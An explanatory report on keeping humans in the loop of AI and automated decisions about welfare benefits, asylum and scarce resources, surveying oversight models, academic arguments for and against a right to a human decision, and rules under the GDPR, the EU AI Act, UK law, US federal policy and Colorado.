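# Human oversight of AI decisions about welfare and scarce resources

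## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets people check, correct or stop its decisions, one at a time or as a whole. Government agencies and companies now use AI to help decide who gets benefits, medical cover, housing, credit, jobs and donor organs. Lawmakers have often responded to the risk of error by requiring a person to take part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

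According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), the phrase "a human in the loop" covers set-ups ranging from trivial monitoring, through a single human action at the end of the process, to close interaction between person and machine. It can describe a clerk who glances down a screen of finished decisions or a doctor who works through a diagnosis with a program's help.

### The systems in use

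"AI" is a loose term too. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to oversight of public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) apply it even to software that follows fixed rules and does not learn. They acknowledge that some people prefer a narrower definition, but they use the wide one because errors in rule-based software and learned models do similar damage, reaching many people at once and leaving applicants struggling to find the cause or contest the result.

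In a fixed-rule system, programmers write the conditions of a benefit into code, which applies them unchanged until someone edits it. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, runs largely this way. *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that companies including Deloitte receive billions of dollars to build the systems that determine eligibility. In states that have expanded Medicaid to additional adults, for example, beneficiaries will have to work or volunteer 80 hours a month, or attend school at least half-time, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). Code can easily compare a person's hours with 80, but getting an accurate count of those hours is difficult.

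A statistical score uses past cases to estimate how likely something is in a new one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance, and a model assesses the risk of fraud before DWP pays it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's official record, describes it as a supervised machine learning classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The legal magazine Counsel explains that the examples were past fraudulent claims for advances. The model gives each claimant a risk score, and DWP staff review the claims that score above a threshold.

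Language models are the newest AI systems used in these decisions. In March, AP (2026) reported that Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. Under the plan described by The Nevada Independent, the tool reviews the material from an appeal hearing, checks it against state law and drafts a ruling. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents. The agency said it had fixed these faults.

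### One application, from form to appeal

Suppose a man loses his job and applies for a weekly benefit. His application might pass through the following stages, though few real systems have all of them in this order.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The agency takes his form and matches it against tax and employer records | A clerk can query a mismatch or ask for a missing payslip |
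| Score | Software applies the rules or estimates a risk | Usually nobody at that moment; people chose the rules, the model and its training data earlier |
| Threshold or ranking | The system compares his score with a cut-off, or places him in order among other applicants | A manager sets the cut-off; an official can pull out a borderline case |
| Recommendation | The system proposes to pay, refuse or investigate | A caseworker can accept the proposal or override it, which means deciding otherwise |
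| Decision | The award or refusal takes effect | An official may have to sign first, or may watch and be able to stop it |
| Notice | The agency tells him the outcome and the reasons | A member of staff can check the letter and answer his questions |
| Appeal | He contests the outcome | A referee or judge can look at the case afresh |

Automation can do much of the work of deciding welfare claims. *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* describes how the DWP moved the core work of Universal Credit from human decision makers to automated systems: determining eligibility, assessing entitlement, calculating payments and detecting fraud.

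Unlike the other points of entry, an appeal happens only if the applicant acts. Its timing also matters. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human review arguably counts as "in the loop" if it comes immediately, before the automated decision takes effect. If an agency wants to stop a benefit but keeps paying until the referee has ruled, the referee can correct a mistake before the claimant loses any income. If the payments stop first, the referee can correct it only after the claimant has gone without the money.

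Crootof and colleagues argue that people are involved even in steps that look fully automated, such as the one in the row for the score, because they design the system, select its data, choose the question it answers and evaluate it afterwards. Whether anyone appears to be "in the loop" also depends on how one describes the task. In their example, if an elevator's task is to move the car to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since elevators stopped having operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. An agency can likewise make the automated part of a decision look smaller than it is by describing its software as merely "calculating" an award.

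### In, on and over the loop

Supermarket self-checkouts illustrate the main positions a person can hold in overseeing automated decisions. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, the till waits for an employee to approve the sale. That employee is in the loop, because a person must act before the decision takes effect. For ordinary groceries, the employee is on the loop: the tills complete each sale by themselves while the employee watches and steps in if something looks wrong. The manager compares the month's takings with the missing stock rather than dealing with particular sales, and she can have the tills adjusted or switched off. Her work is system oversight, or control of the decision system as a whole through approval, audit, monitoring and shutdown. She might be described as over the loop; *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to trustworthy AI, uses the corresponding term "human-in-command".

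Nevada's appeals tool keeps a person in the loop because a referee must sign off on each ruling. Kansas uses selective review, in which only some cases go to a person. Its labor department has rebuilt its unemployment system so that software decides some claims automatically and staff concentrate on those that need human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Staff are on the loop for the automated claims only if someone watches those decisions and can step in.

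People are off the loop when nobody reviews a system's decisions. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a company whose software scans résumés and recorded interviews and rejects candidates without human review. They count anyone involved in a particular decision as "in the loop", including some people whom others would place on the loop, and they do not require the person to be good at the job. Data protection law focuses more narrowly on "solely automated" decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement.

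### One case or the whole system

In a case review, a person checks one decision about one individual. Most people picture this when they hear "human oversight". Reviewers find different faults through case review than through system oversight.

The DWP's own assessment of its Universal Credit advances model found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to prove correct on human review. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's conclusion that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". An official reviewing one flagged claim, however carefully, cannot see this age pattern, because finding it requires comparing many claims. But a table of referral rates will not show that the software misread one woman's payslip.

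Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction, using examples from medicine. In "real-time oversight", a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In "systemic oversight", a designer watches many results for drift (a gradual change in the model's performance) and may retrain the model. They add "compliance oversight", in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering the retraining. Systemic and compliance oversight are both forms of what this report calls system oversight.

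A deployer, meaning the agency or company that uses the system, can have plenty of one kind of oversight and little of the other. Officials at Britain's Home Office decide every asylum claim, with the help of case summaries written by a language model, but the tool that writes the summaries is barely tested. Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

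Specialists disagree about which stage of oversight to emphasize. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors EU institutions' use of personal data, regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before harm occurs. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want people involved in individual decisions, but they think public benefits call for a wider approach that starts with the choice of whether to use AI at all.

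### Qualifying and competing

Eligibility decisions depend only on whether a person meets the conditions. Anyone who qualifies for Medicaid is entitled to it, and one person's enrolment does not use up another's place. A reviewer can judge each decision from the applicant's own file.

Allocation divides a fixed supply, so giving more to one person leaves less for others. A donor kidney can go to only one patient, but a hospital may have twenty who meet the medical conditions. An allocation system therefore has to rank patients as well as check their eligibility, and a reviewer who moves one patient up the list moves someone else down.

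Many programs mix the two. A family may have to qualify for public housing and then wait its turn for a flat. A program can also shift from one towards the other when its budget shrinks or applications rise. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that agencies use algorithms to stretch scarce resources or cut costs in these conditions, with or without an explicit change of policy. Applicants may still be assessed on need but have to score more points to get help.

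### Wrongful refusal and wrongful grant

An adverse decision refuses, cuts or withdraws something that a person sought or had. It is a wrongful refusal if the person should have received that thing under the rules. A wrongful grant is an award to someone who should not have received it under the rules.

Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants harm different people. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant and anyone who depends on them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban link the mistaken loss of health cover to long-term illness and even death. The cost of a wrongful grant is usually spread thinly across taxpayers or an insurer's other customers, though the recipient may pay later if the agency reclaims the money. When a scarce resource goes to the wrong person, the next person in line loses out and may never know. People who are refused have a reason to appeal, and people paid by mistake mostly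 do not, so appeals give the agency evidence about wrongful refusals but very little about wrongful grants.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a request catches more fraud but also flags more genuine requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for an advance and 50 of the requests are fraudulent. At a high threshold, the model flags 100 requests, of which 30 are fraudulent and 70 genuine, and misses 20 frauds. At a lower threshold, it flags 250, of which 45 are fraudulent and 205 genuine, and misses 5. The change stops 15 more frauds if the reviewers recognise them, but it makes 135 more honest people wait for a review. Somebody has to decide whether that is worth it, because no statistical method can settle the question.

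The example also shows a limit of selective review. An honest person with a high score is wrongly refused only if the reviewer wrongly agrees with the flag, so review can prevent that mistake. But frauds that score below the threshold never reach a reviewer, so checking the flagged cases more carefully will not find them.

### Equal rules and the individual case

Officials made these choices long before computers did. In his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion in their work. He argued that the routines and shortcuts they adopt under heavy caseloads become the policy that citizens get, regardless of the statute.

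When officials have discretion, two applicants with the same facts may get different answers because one met a tired or prejudiced official. Uniform rules guard against that, but no rule-writer foresees everything. A waiter might work only 78 of the required 80 hours in a month because a flood closed the restaurant. A program that checks only the total treats him like everyone else with 78 hours. A caseworker might ask whether an exemption applies, or whether the afternoon he spent clearing mud from a neighbour's house counts as volunteering. Even if she can't waive the rule, she may still have considerable discretion over the facts she applies it to.

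In an account of its appeals tool published by NASCIO (2025), the association of American states' chief information officers, Nevada presents consistent application of the law across all cases as a matter of fairness. It also expects referees to have more time for "nuanced legal interpretation". These aims can coexist, but a referee who finds that an unusual case deserves an unusual answer has to depart from the tool's draft. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that human judgment can let bias in, but think it necessary because no automated system can account for all circumstances. The EDPS would have a welfare system detect difficult cases and pass them to a person, such as those where income records contradict the applicant's declaration or where no document proves the hardship.

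A human reviewer needs to form a view of the case, and a recommendation on the screen can make that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias may approve a mistaken refusal even when the evidence against it is in the file.

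## Why should a person supervise decisions about welfare and scarce goods?

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check because the program flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told the story in a 2016 book. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) examined the case for letting anyone judged by a program insist on a human decision, and rejected it. He thinks Taylor's story is misleading, although most readers would conclude from it that a person should check such results.

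Defenders of human supervision have at least five arguments, and Huq's objections apply to most of them. A much more accurate AI would weaken some of these arguments more than others. They also support different kinds of supervision: reviewing every case, reviewing a case when the person affected requests it, or controlling the system as a whole. Huq opposes a right that individuals claim case by case, but he doesn't object to audits.

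### Catching errors

A person should check a program's decisions because some mistakes show up only in facts missing from the data the program uses. A person can go and find those facts.

Huq replies that we can learn little about the total number of mistakes from one rescued applicant. Where a person and a machine-learning tool can both do a task, he finds that the tool often makes fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which relying on a program's forecasts could have cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He also points to Flint, Michigan, which dropped a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer of these pipes.

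An agency also cannot assume that a reviewer will fix the program's mistakes without adding her own. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 but also reverses 40 of the 950 correct decisions, the errors rise from 50 to 60. If the software errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and reverses a share *s* of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only when *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). For a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors, this means reversing less than about 3% of the correct decisions when the software is wrong 5% of the time, and less than about 0.6% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

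Huq also sees problems with limiting review to people who appeal a refusal. He expects wealth, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. The Catherine Taylors will appeal, but so will people he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the program refused correctly but who persuade the reviewer to reverse the decision. Each of them may take a benefit that a needier person could have had. If the program lacks some fact that matters for many applicants, he would rather the agency improve the data than correct cases one at a time.

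Some of this applies poorly to welfare. The override studies that Huq relies on mostly concern reoffending, where both the probation officer and the program are used to predict what someone will do. Whether a criminal record belongs to an applicant is a question of fact, and the applicant may have proof. Even where the law lists exactly which facts count, an applicant can dispute whether the agency has them right, though Huq argues that such rules leave a reviewer little to hear. He concedes that agencies may have financial incentives to keep flawed records, and that individual reviews might help reveal faults in the whole system.

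Even so, better AI weakens this argument more than any of the others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on different grounds, partly because they expect the appeal to error-catching to "wear thin as technology evolves". The argument won't disappear, because even an excellent program will refuse the wrong person if it has someone else's record. It supports auditing the data and offering review on request. The case for having a person read every file depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch.

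### Judging the individual case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that individual justice needs human judgment regardless of error rates. Individual justice requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and a model can only generalise.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains that a model treats people who share the same recorded features alike. Adding features makes these groups smaller, but the model still treats everyone within a group the same way. If the agency adds a box for floods, the program can excuse the waiter whose flooded restaurant left him two hours short. But it will also excuse everyone else who ticks the box, including people who could easily have made up the hours, and it still won't excuse a cleaner who lost two hours to a bus strike.

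Huq doubts that people are so different. Good human judgment also relies on generalisations, and programs can take in a great deal of individual detail. The second point is stronger now than when he wrote, because a language model can read the waiter's own letter and doesn't need a form with a box for floods. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) supports the first point, reporting findings that a simple decision tree using a handful of cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. These findings give claimants reason to expect less from a typical reviewer. They don't refute Binns, whose claim is about what justice requires, and the same paper allows that a court may value individual treatment for moral reasons even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

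Huq does think the kind of evidence matters when a decision assigns responsibility for a past act. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend in the room believes it because she is looking at it. The owner would believe it whatever the screen was showing. Huq has no objection to using evidence like the owner's for predictions, but he considers it weaker for assigning responsibility. A penalty based on what people of a certain type usually do won't deter anyone, since they can't change the verdict by changing their own conduct. He thinks this affects few government programs, as most of them make predictions. Yet an accusation of benefit fraud is about a past act, and a fraud score is based on what similar people usually do. By Huq's own distinction, a high score may justify looking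 at a claim but is a poor basis for punishing the claimant. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, goes further on criminal justice, arguing that predictive tools infringe a right to be treated as an individual even when they are accurate and fair.

A more damaging objection is that human discretion can make the outcome depend on who handles the case. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Clerks generally assigned the cases at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

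Huq uses the example of the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court made these binding guidelines advisory in 2005. One study he cites found that disparities between judges then doubled, so a defendant assigned to a harsh judge might serve six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial gaps in sentences.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people deciding badly does not necessarily mean machines would be an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that the comparison leaves out. Consistency is also worth less when the answer is wrong, as when software misreads everyone's payslips in the same way. Neither argument helps the Colombian whose case went to the 5% judge. An agency that wants discretion has to manage it, for instance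 by comparing reviewers' refusal rates and having a second person read a sample of their files.

Binns recognises that human judgment is in tension with consistency, and adds that using it unevenly could itself be unjust if some groups get a person's attention and others get only the program. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, accepts parts of both positions, arguing that a general right to a human decision may be unwise but that decisions requiring ethical and contextual analysis need human judgment. This seems about right for welfare. Greater accuracy doesn't answer Binns's objection, which is about how the decision is made. But his argument supports having a person decide each case only where the rules leave something to judge, such as hardship, good cause or a person's need for care. In those cases, review on request is second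 best, since the people who ask will not always be the ones with unusual circumstances.

### Having someone answer for the decision

A woman who loses her income can fairly ask who decided that and why. Anyone with that power over her should have to explain how they used it and face consequences for misusing it. Software can print an explanation, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out, so a person or an institution has to be accountable for its decisions.

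Huq questions whether the need for reasons justifies requiring a human decision. Public bodies often act without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court typically does when it declines to hear an appeal. He also argues that automated decisions rest on human reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. Once those reasons are in code, officials may find it harder to bend them to suit a particular result. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody reasoned at all. But if an agency counts a claimant's payslips as missing when she sent them on time, she needs someone to explain why, and a designer can only explain why missing payslips count against applicants in general.

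Having a person sign each decision may not produce that explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for its unemployment appeals tool, which was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee revises the tool's draft instead of signing it, the agency investigates the discrepancy. The short time per case and the prospect of an investigation give the referee good reason to sign. The claimant can then blame a named person, but that person may have supplied few of the reasons for the decision.

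Green warns that oversight rules let agencies and software vendors shift the blame for a faulty system to junior staff in this way. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) proposes keeping responsibility with the organisation instead. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the deployer remains accountable and the reviewer acts as its agent. Levitina recommends that deployers assess their reviewers' competence and performance as well as the software, because reviewers have prejudices of their own.

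Responsibility is hard to trace if nobody knows which tools staff are using. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs. Gaps in human accountability were among the five main problems they found. Interviewees also described council staff secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. The researchers recruited this small sample partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common this is. But when it happens, an official may unknowingly give an incomplete answer to a parent who asks how the council reached its decision.

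More accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still need to answer for them. This need for accountability is mainly a reason to have people control the system as a whole. A senior official who approved the software, receives its error reports and can switch it off is more responsible for its mistakes than a reviewer who has five minutes to check a decision.

### Getting a hearing

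In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The court based this on due process, the constitutional requirement that government follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied the idea to automated systems. Government owes people notice of a decision against them and a chance to answer it, but according to Green's summary of Citron's concern, automated decisions often come without notice or any meaningful way to inspect and challenge them. The process therefore needs a decision-maker who can hear the challenge and respond.

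Citron's examples include Colorado, where programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A claimant affected by one of these rules had a sound legal argument, but it could help only if the person hearing it knew the law independently of the code.

Huq is unconvinced that a hearing needs a human listener. He points out that appearing before an official can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger goes through your failings and may simply dislike you. People on welfare already face stigma, and some might prefer an impersonal screen. A separate program may also explain a complex score better than an official could. He suspects that the demand for a person may amount to "little more than an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also says that public preferences could shift towards decisions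 by AI.

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, answers this kind of objection with a passage from Plato. In it, one doctor learns from his patients, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they consent, while another just prescribes. Plato's speakers judge the first to be much better, so the manner of treatment matters as well as the cure. There is also a practical argument for hearing people. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have linked the chance to be heard with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later researchers have challenged that evidence.

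Neither reply proves that the listener must be human. Language models can now read a claimant's letter, consider new evidence and write back. A separate program might well spot a mismatched record, so Levitina goes too far in holding that the final arbiter of a challenge to an automated decision could not logically be another automated layer. Independence is harder to secure. If a claimant says that the agency has misread the law, a second program that the agency built on the same reading will not help her. At present, the obvious person to hear her is a judge or referee outside the agency's chain of command, preferably one who can also order the agency to change its code.

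Better AI might therefore take over much of the listening, but people would still need an independent body with power over the agency. On this argument, they should be able to request a review and should get notice in time to do so. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process, in addition to system-wide regulation.

### Judges who could be judged

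Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that people should go on judging people even if machines become better at it, at least in settings like the criminal jury trial, their main example. In a democracy, they say, those who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. A juror can imagine herself on trial because, unlike a program, she could one day be tried.

In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that being able to trade places makes mercy possible, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already questioned mercy as a basis for any right, since by definition nobody is entitled to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) offers a more direct reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. We want human judges to be open to judgment because of the good that it does, and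 an AI judge might achieve the same good by other means. A human judge who could never be a defendant might grow callous or favour her own class, but a program belongs to no class. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that they value the equality of judge and judged for itself, so achieving its benefits by other means would not replace it.

The argument fits welfare offices less well than juries. Jurors come from the general public for a single trial, while a benefits official has a steady salary and may never expect to claim. She could in theory trade places with the claimant but still find that hard to imagine. Panels that include former claimants would come closer to the ideal. Many benefit rules also don't allow for mercy, although officials can show some when they decide whether to waive a debt or accept a late form.

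By design, this argument does not depend on accuracy. It is demanding because it requires a human judge in every case it covers, and it has the most disputed premise of the five. On its own, it would be a poor guide to welfare policy.

### Why benefits, care and housing are different

Shops and streaming services also make automated decisions about people, and few of us want a human to review them. A customer who is refused a discount loses a few pounds and can go elsewhere, but a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit may fall behind on the rent. Human review of welfare decisions may therefore be worthwhile even if it raises the total number of errors, because preventing one wrongful refusal may justify several wrongful grants.

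Some of the harm is also permanent. An agency can repay six months of missed benefit, but it can't give back the flat a family lost in the third month, or undo the damage to a patient who went without medicine. It therefore matters a great deal whether an appeal comes before or after the payments stop.

People affected by these decisions also need human oversight because they depend on the agency. A dissatisfied customer can leave a shop, which gives the shop some reason to fix its software, but a Medicaid patient cannot switch to another Medicaid program. She can apply pressure only by complaining, so she needs someone who has to listen and answer. The agency also holds most of the information about how it decided. Huq takes this imbalance of power seriously but doubts that individual rights will correct it, since scattered and vulnerable people rarely manage to use them together. He does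 accept that requiring a person can slow down the use of state power, which automation makes easier. Some delay may be welcome when an agency proposes to cut off thousands of households overnight.

### A right to a better machine

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the program would not rely on flawed training data and would meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require. On this view, the main question for Catherine Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed. Its error in her case does not settle the matter, since criminal courts also accept that they will convict some innocent people.

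The comparison with criminal courts supports her more than him, because courts accept a risk of error but also let the convicted person appeal. Taylor could show that a record wasn't hers far more easily than she could show that a national screening program was badly calibrated. A right to a good system is valuable, but she would need someone with access to the system's data to enforce it for her.

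Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, shares much of Huq's scepticism. He finds that the European right to a human decision has failed in every respect, from accuracy to dignity. Unlike Huq, he concludes that people should be involved before, after and above the loop, as well as in it.

Huq's own limits on automation also leave people much to decide. He considers machines unsuitable where past data are thin, where nobody can measure the thing to be predicted, or where the decision has an ethical component. Ranking patients for a donor kidney, for example, involves a moral question. A program can estimate how many years each patient would gain from the transplant, but people have to decide whether five extra years for one patient should outweigh another's longer wait before the program can rank them.

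## What does the law require, and when does a review count as real?

A claimant's right to insist on a human decision usually depends on what part the software played. European data protection law gives people rights when a program decides alone. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that serve certain listed purposes, including welfare, regardless of who makes the final decision. A Colorado statute, effective 1 January 2027, applies when an AI output influences the outcome. An agency could therefore owe a claimant different things under each law, even if it used the same score and the same caseworker.

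Lawmakers also need a way to tell a real review from a token one. Without it, a deployer could avoid most duties by paying someone to click "approve".

### Decisions that a program takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a benefit. A deployer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Welfare agencies usually rely on legislation, and Article 22 leaves it to that legislation to provide "suitable measures" of protection, so benefit claimants' safeguards depend on what their lawmakers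 wrote.

Because the rule applies only to "solely" automated decisions, deployers may try to avoid it by adding a reviewer who has no real influence. To prevent this, European data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. If staff routinely apply a computer-generated profile and never affect the result, the decision still counts as solely automated under the guidelines.

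In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the law would have a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to.

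This ruling matters for welfare because agencies also buy scores. If officials nearly always follow a contractor's fraud score, a claimant can argue that the contractor made the decision when it calculated the score, even though an official signed it. The court did not say how much reliance is enough. An official who agrees with the score in 97% of cases may be deferring to it or may be reading every file and reaching the same answer, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

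Britain loosened the starting rule on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR came into force. Deployers can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use specially protected data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

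The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains the test for a real review in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), guidance that was still a draft when the ICO updated it on 31 March. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. She should meet this standard for every person affected, before the decision takes effect.

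Spot checks fail the test because some people's cases are never checked. A British agency that copied Kansas by letting software settle simple claims would be making solely automated decisions about those claimants, however carefully staff handled the rest. The agency could lawfully do this, but it would owe those claimants the safeguards. The ICO also does not count the people who designed the system or entered the data as human involvement, whereas Crootof and colleagues do count designers.

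The draft does not make clear whether older software makes decisions. In the ICO's view, a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, but a program that profiles claimants to work out their entitlement does make decisions. Code that stops payments at 79 hours because the rule is 80 falls somewhere between these examples, even though one mistake in it could cut off thousands of people.

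Both versions of the GDPR also give deployers an incentive to pass off a token check as a meaningful review. A meaningful review before the decision takes it outside these articles, so the claimant loses the right to demand human intervention afterwards and the deployer saves work. A claimant who has only seen a letter would struggle to prove that the check was a token one. The ICO tells deployers to record how the person took part, which would give an investigator some evidence to examine.

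### Systems that serve listed purposes

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk according to their purpose, which avoids much of the argument about whether a person or the system made a decision. Point 5(a) of its Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These systems stay on the list even if a caseworker signs off on the decisions. The Act makes an exception for tools that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work, but never for tools that profile people.

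Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to build it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles make review possible, but they don't require anyone to review each claim and set no minimum time for a review. An agency that gives its trained officials an override button and 400 cases a day could argue that it has complied, although a regulator might answer that "necessary support" includes enough time. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but the Act gives them no right to have a person reconsider the decision. Under both the AI Act and the GDPR, each member state decides whether its public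 bodies can be fined, so a welfare agency may risk less than a bank.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems. Until then, European claimants depend mainly on the GDPR and national law.

The US government uses a similar trigger for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and arrange human oversight. Where practicable, people affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief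 AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies. Americans apply for Medicaid, food aid and unemployment benefits through their states, so the memorandum does little for most of the claimants discussed so far. Some federal programs have their own rules, such as Medicare's requirement that a clinician review certain refusals of care. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has a standard for automated benefit decisions that combines checks on the system with a way for clients to challenge the outcome.

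### Scores that influence a decision

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on notice, data correction and human review. It covers education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits.

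Colorado's act applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or recommending an answer. Under the GDPR, a claim falls outside Article 22 if a caseworker reviews it properly and doesn't rely too heavily on the score. Colorado's act may still cover the same claim, because the score can influence even a caseworker who reviews it properly.

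The act gives welfare claimants less protection than its list of subjects suggests. Most of its duties do not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to their contractors. HIPAA's regulations count Medicaid as a health plan, so the act seems to leave out Medicaid decisions. The act also exempts fraud prevention, which might well cover a model like the one DWP uses for Universal Credit advances. A deployer must be "a person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a software contractor better than a state benefits office.

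Another exemption covers tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review. A program that summarises asylum files, like the Home Office's, would probably qualify. Nevada's appeals tool would be a harder case, because a draft ruling also amounts to a recommendation about who should win.

The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general, who adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. Rule 6.2 covers outputs that rank, score or classify a person or make a recommendation about them. If the deployer reviews such an output before or during the decision, the rule presumes that the output materially influenced the result unless the deployer proves otherwise. Without this presumption, someone else would have to prove what an official was thinking.

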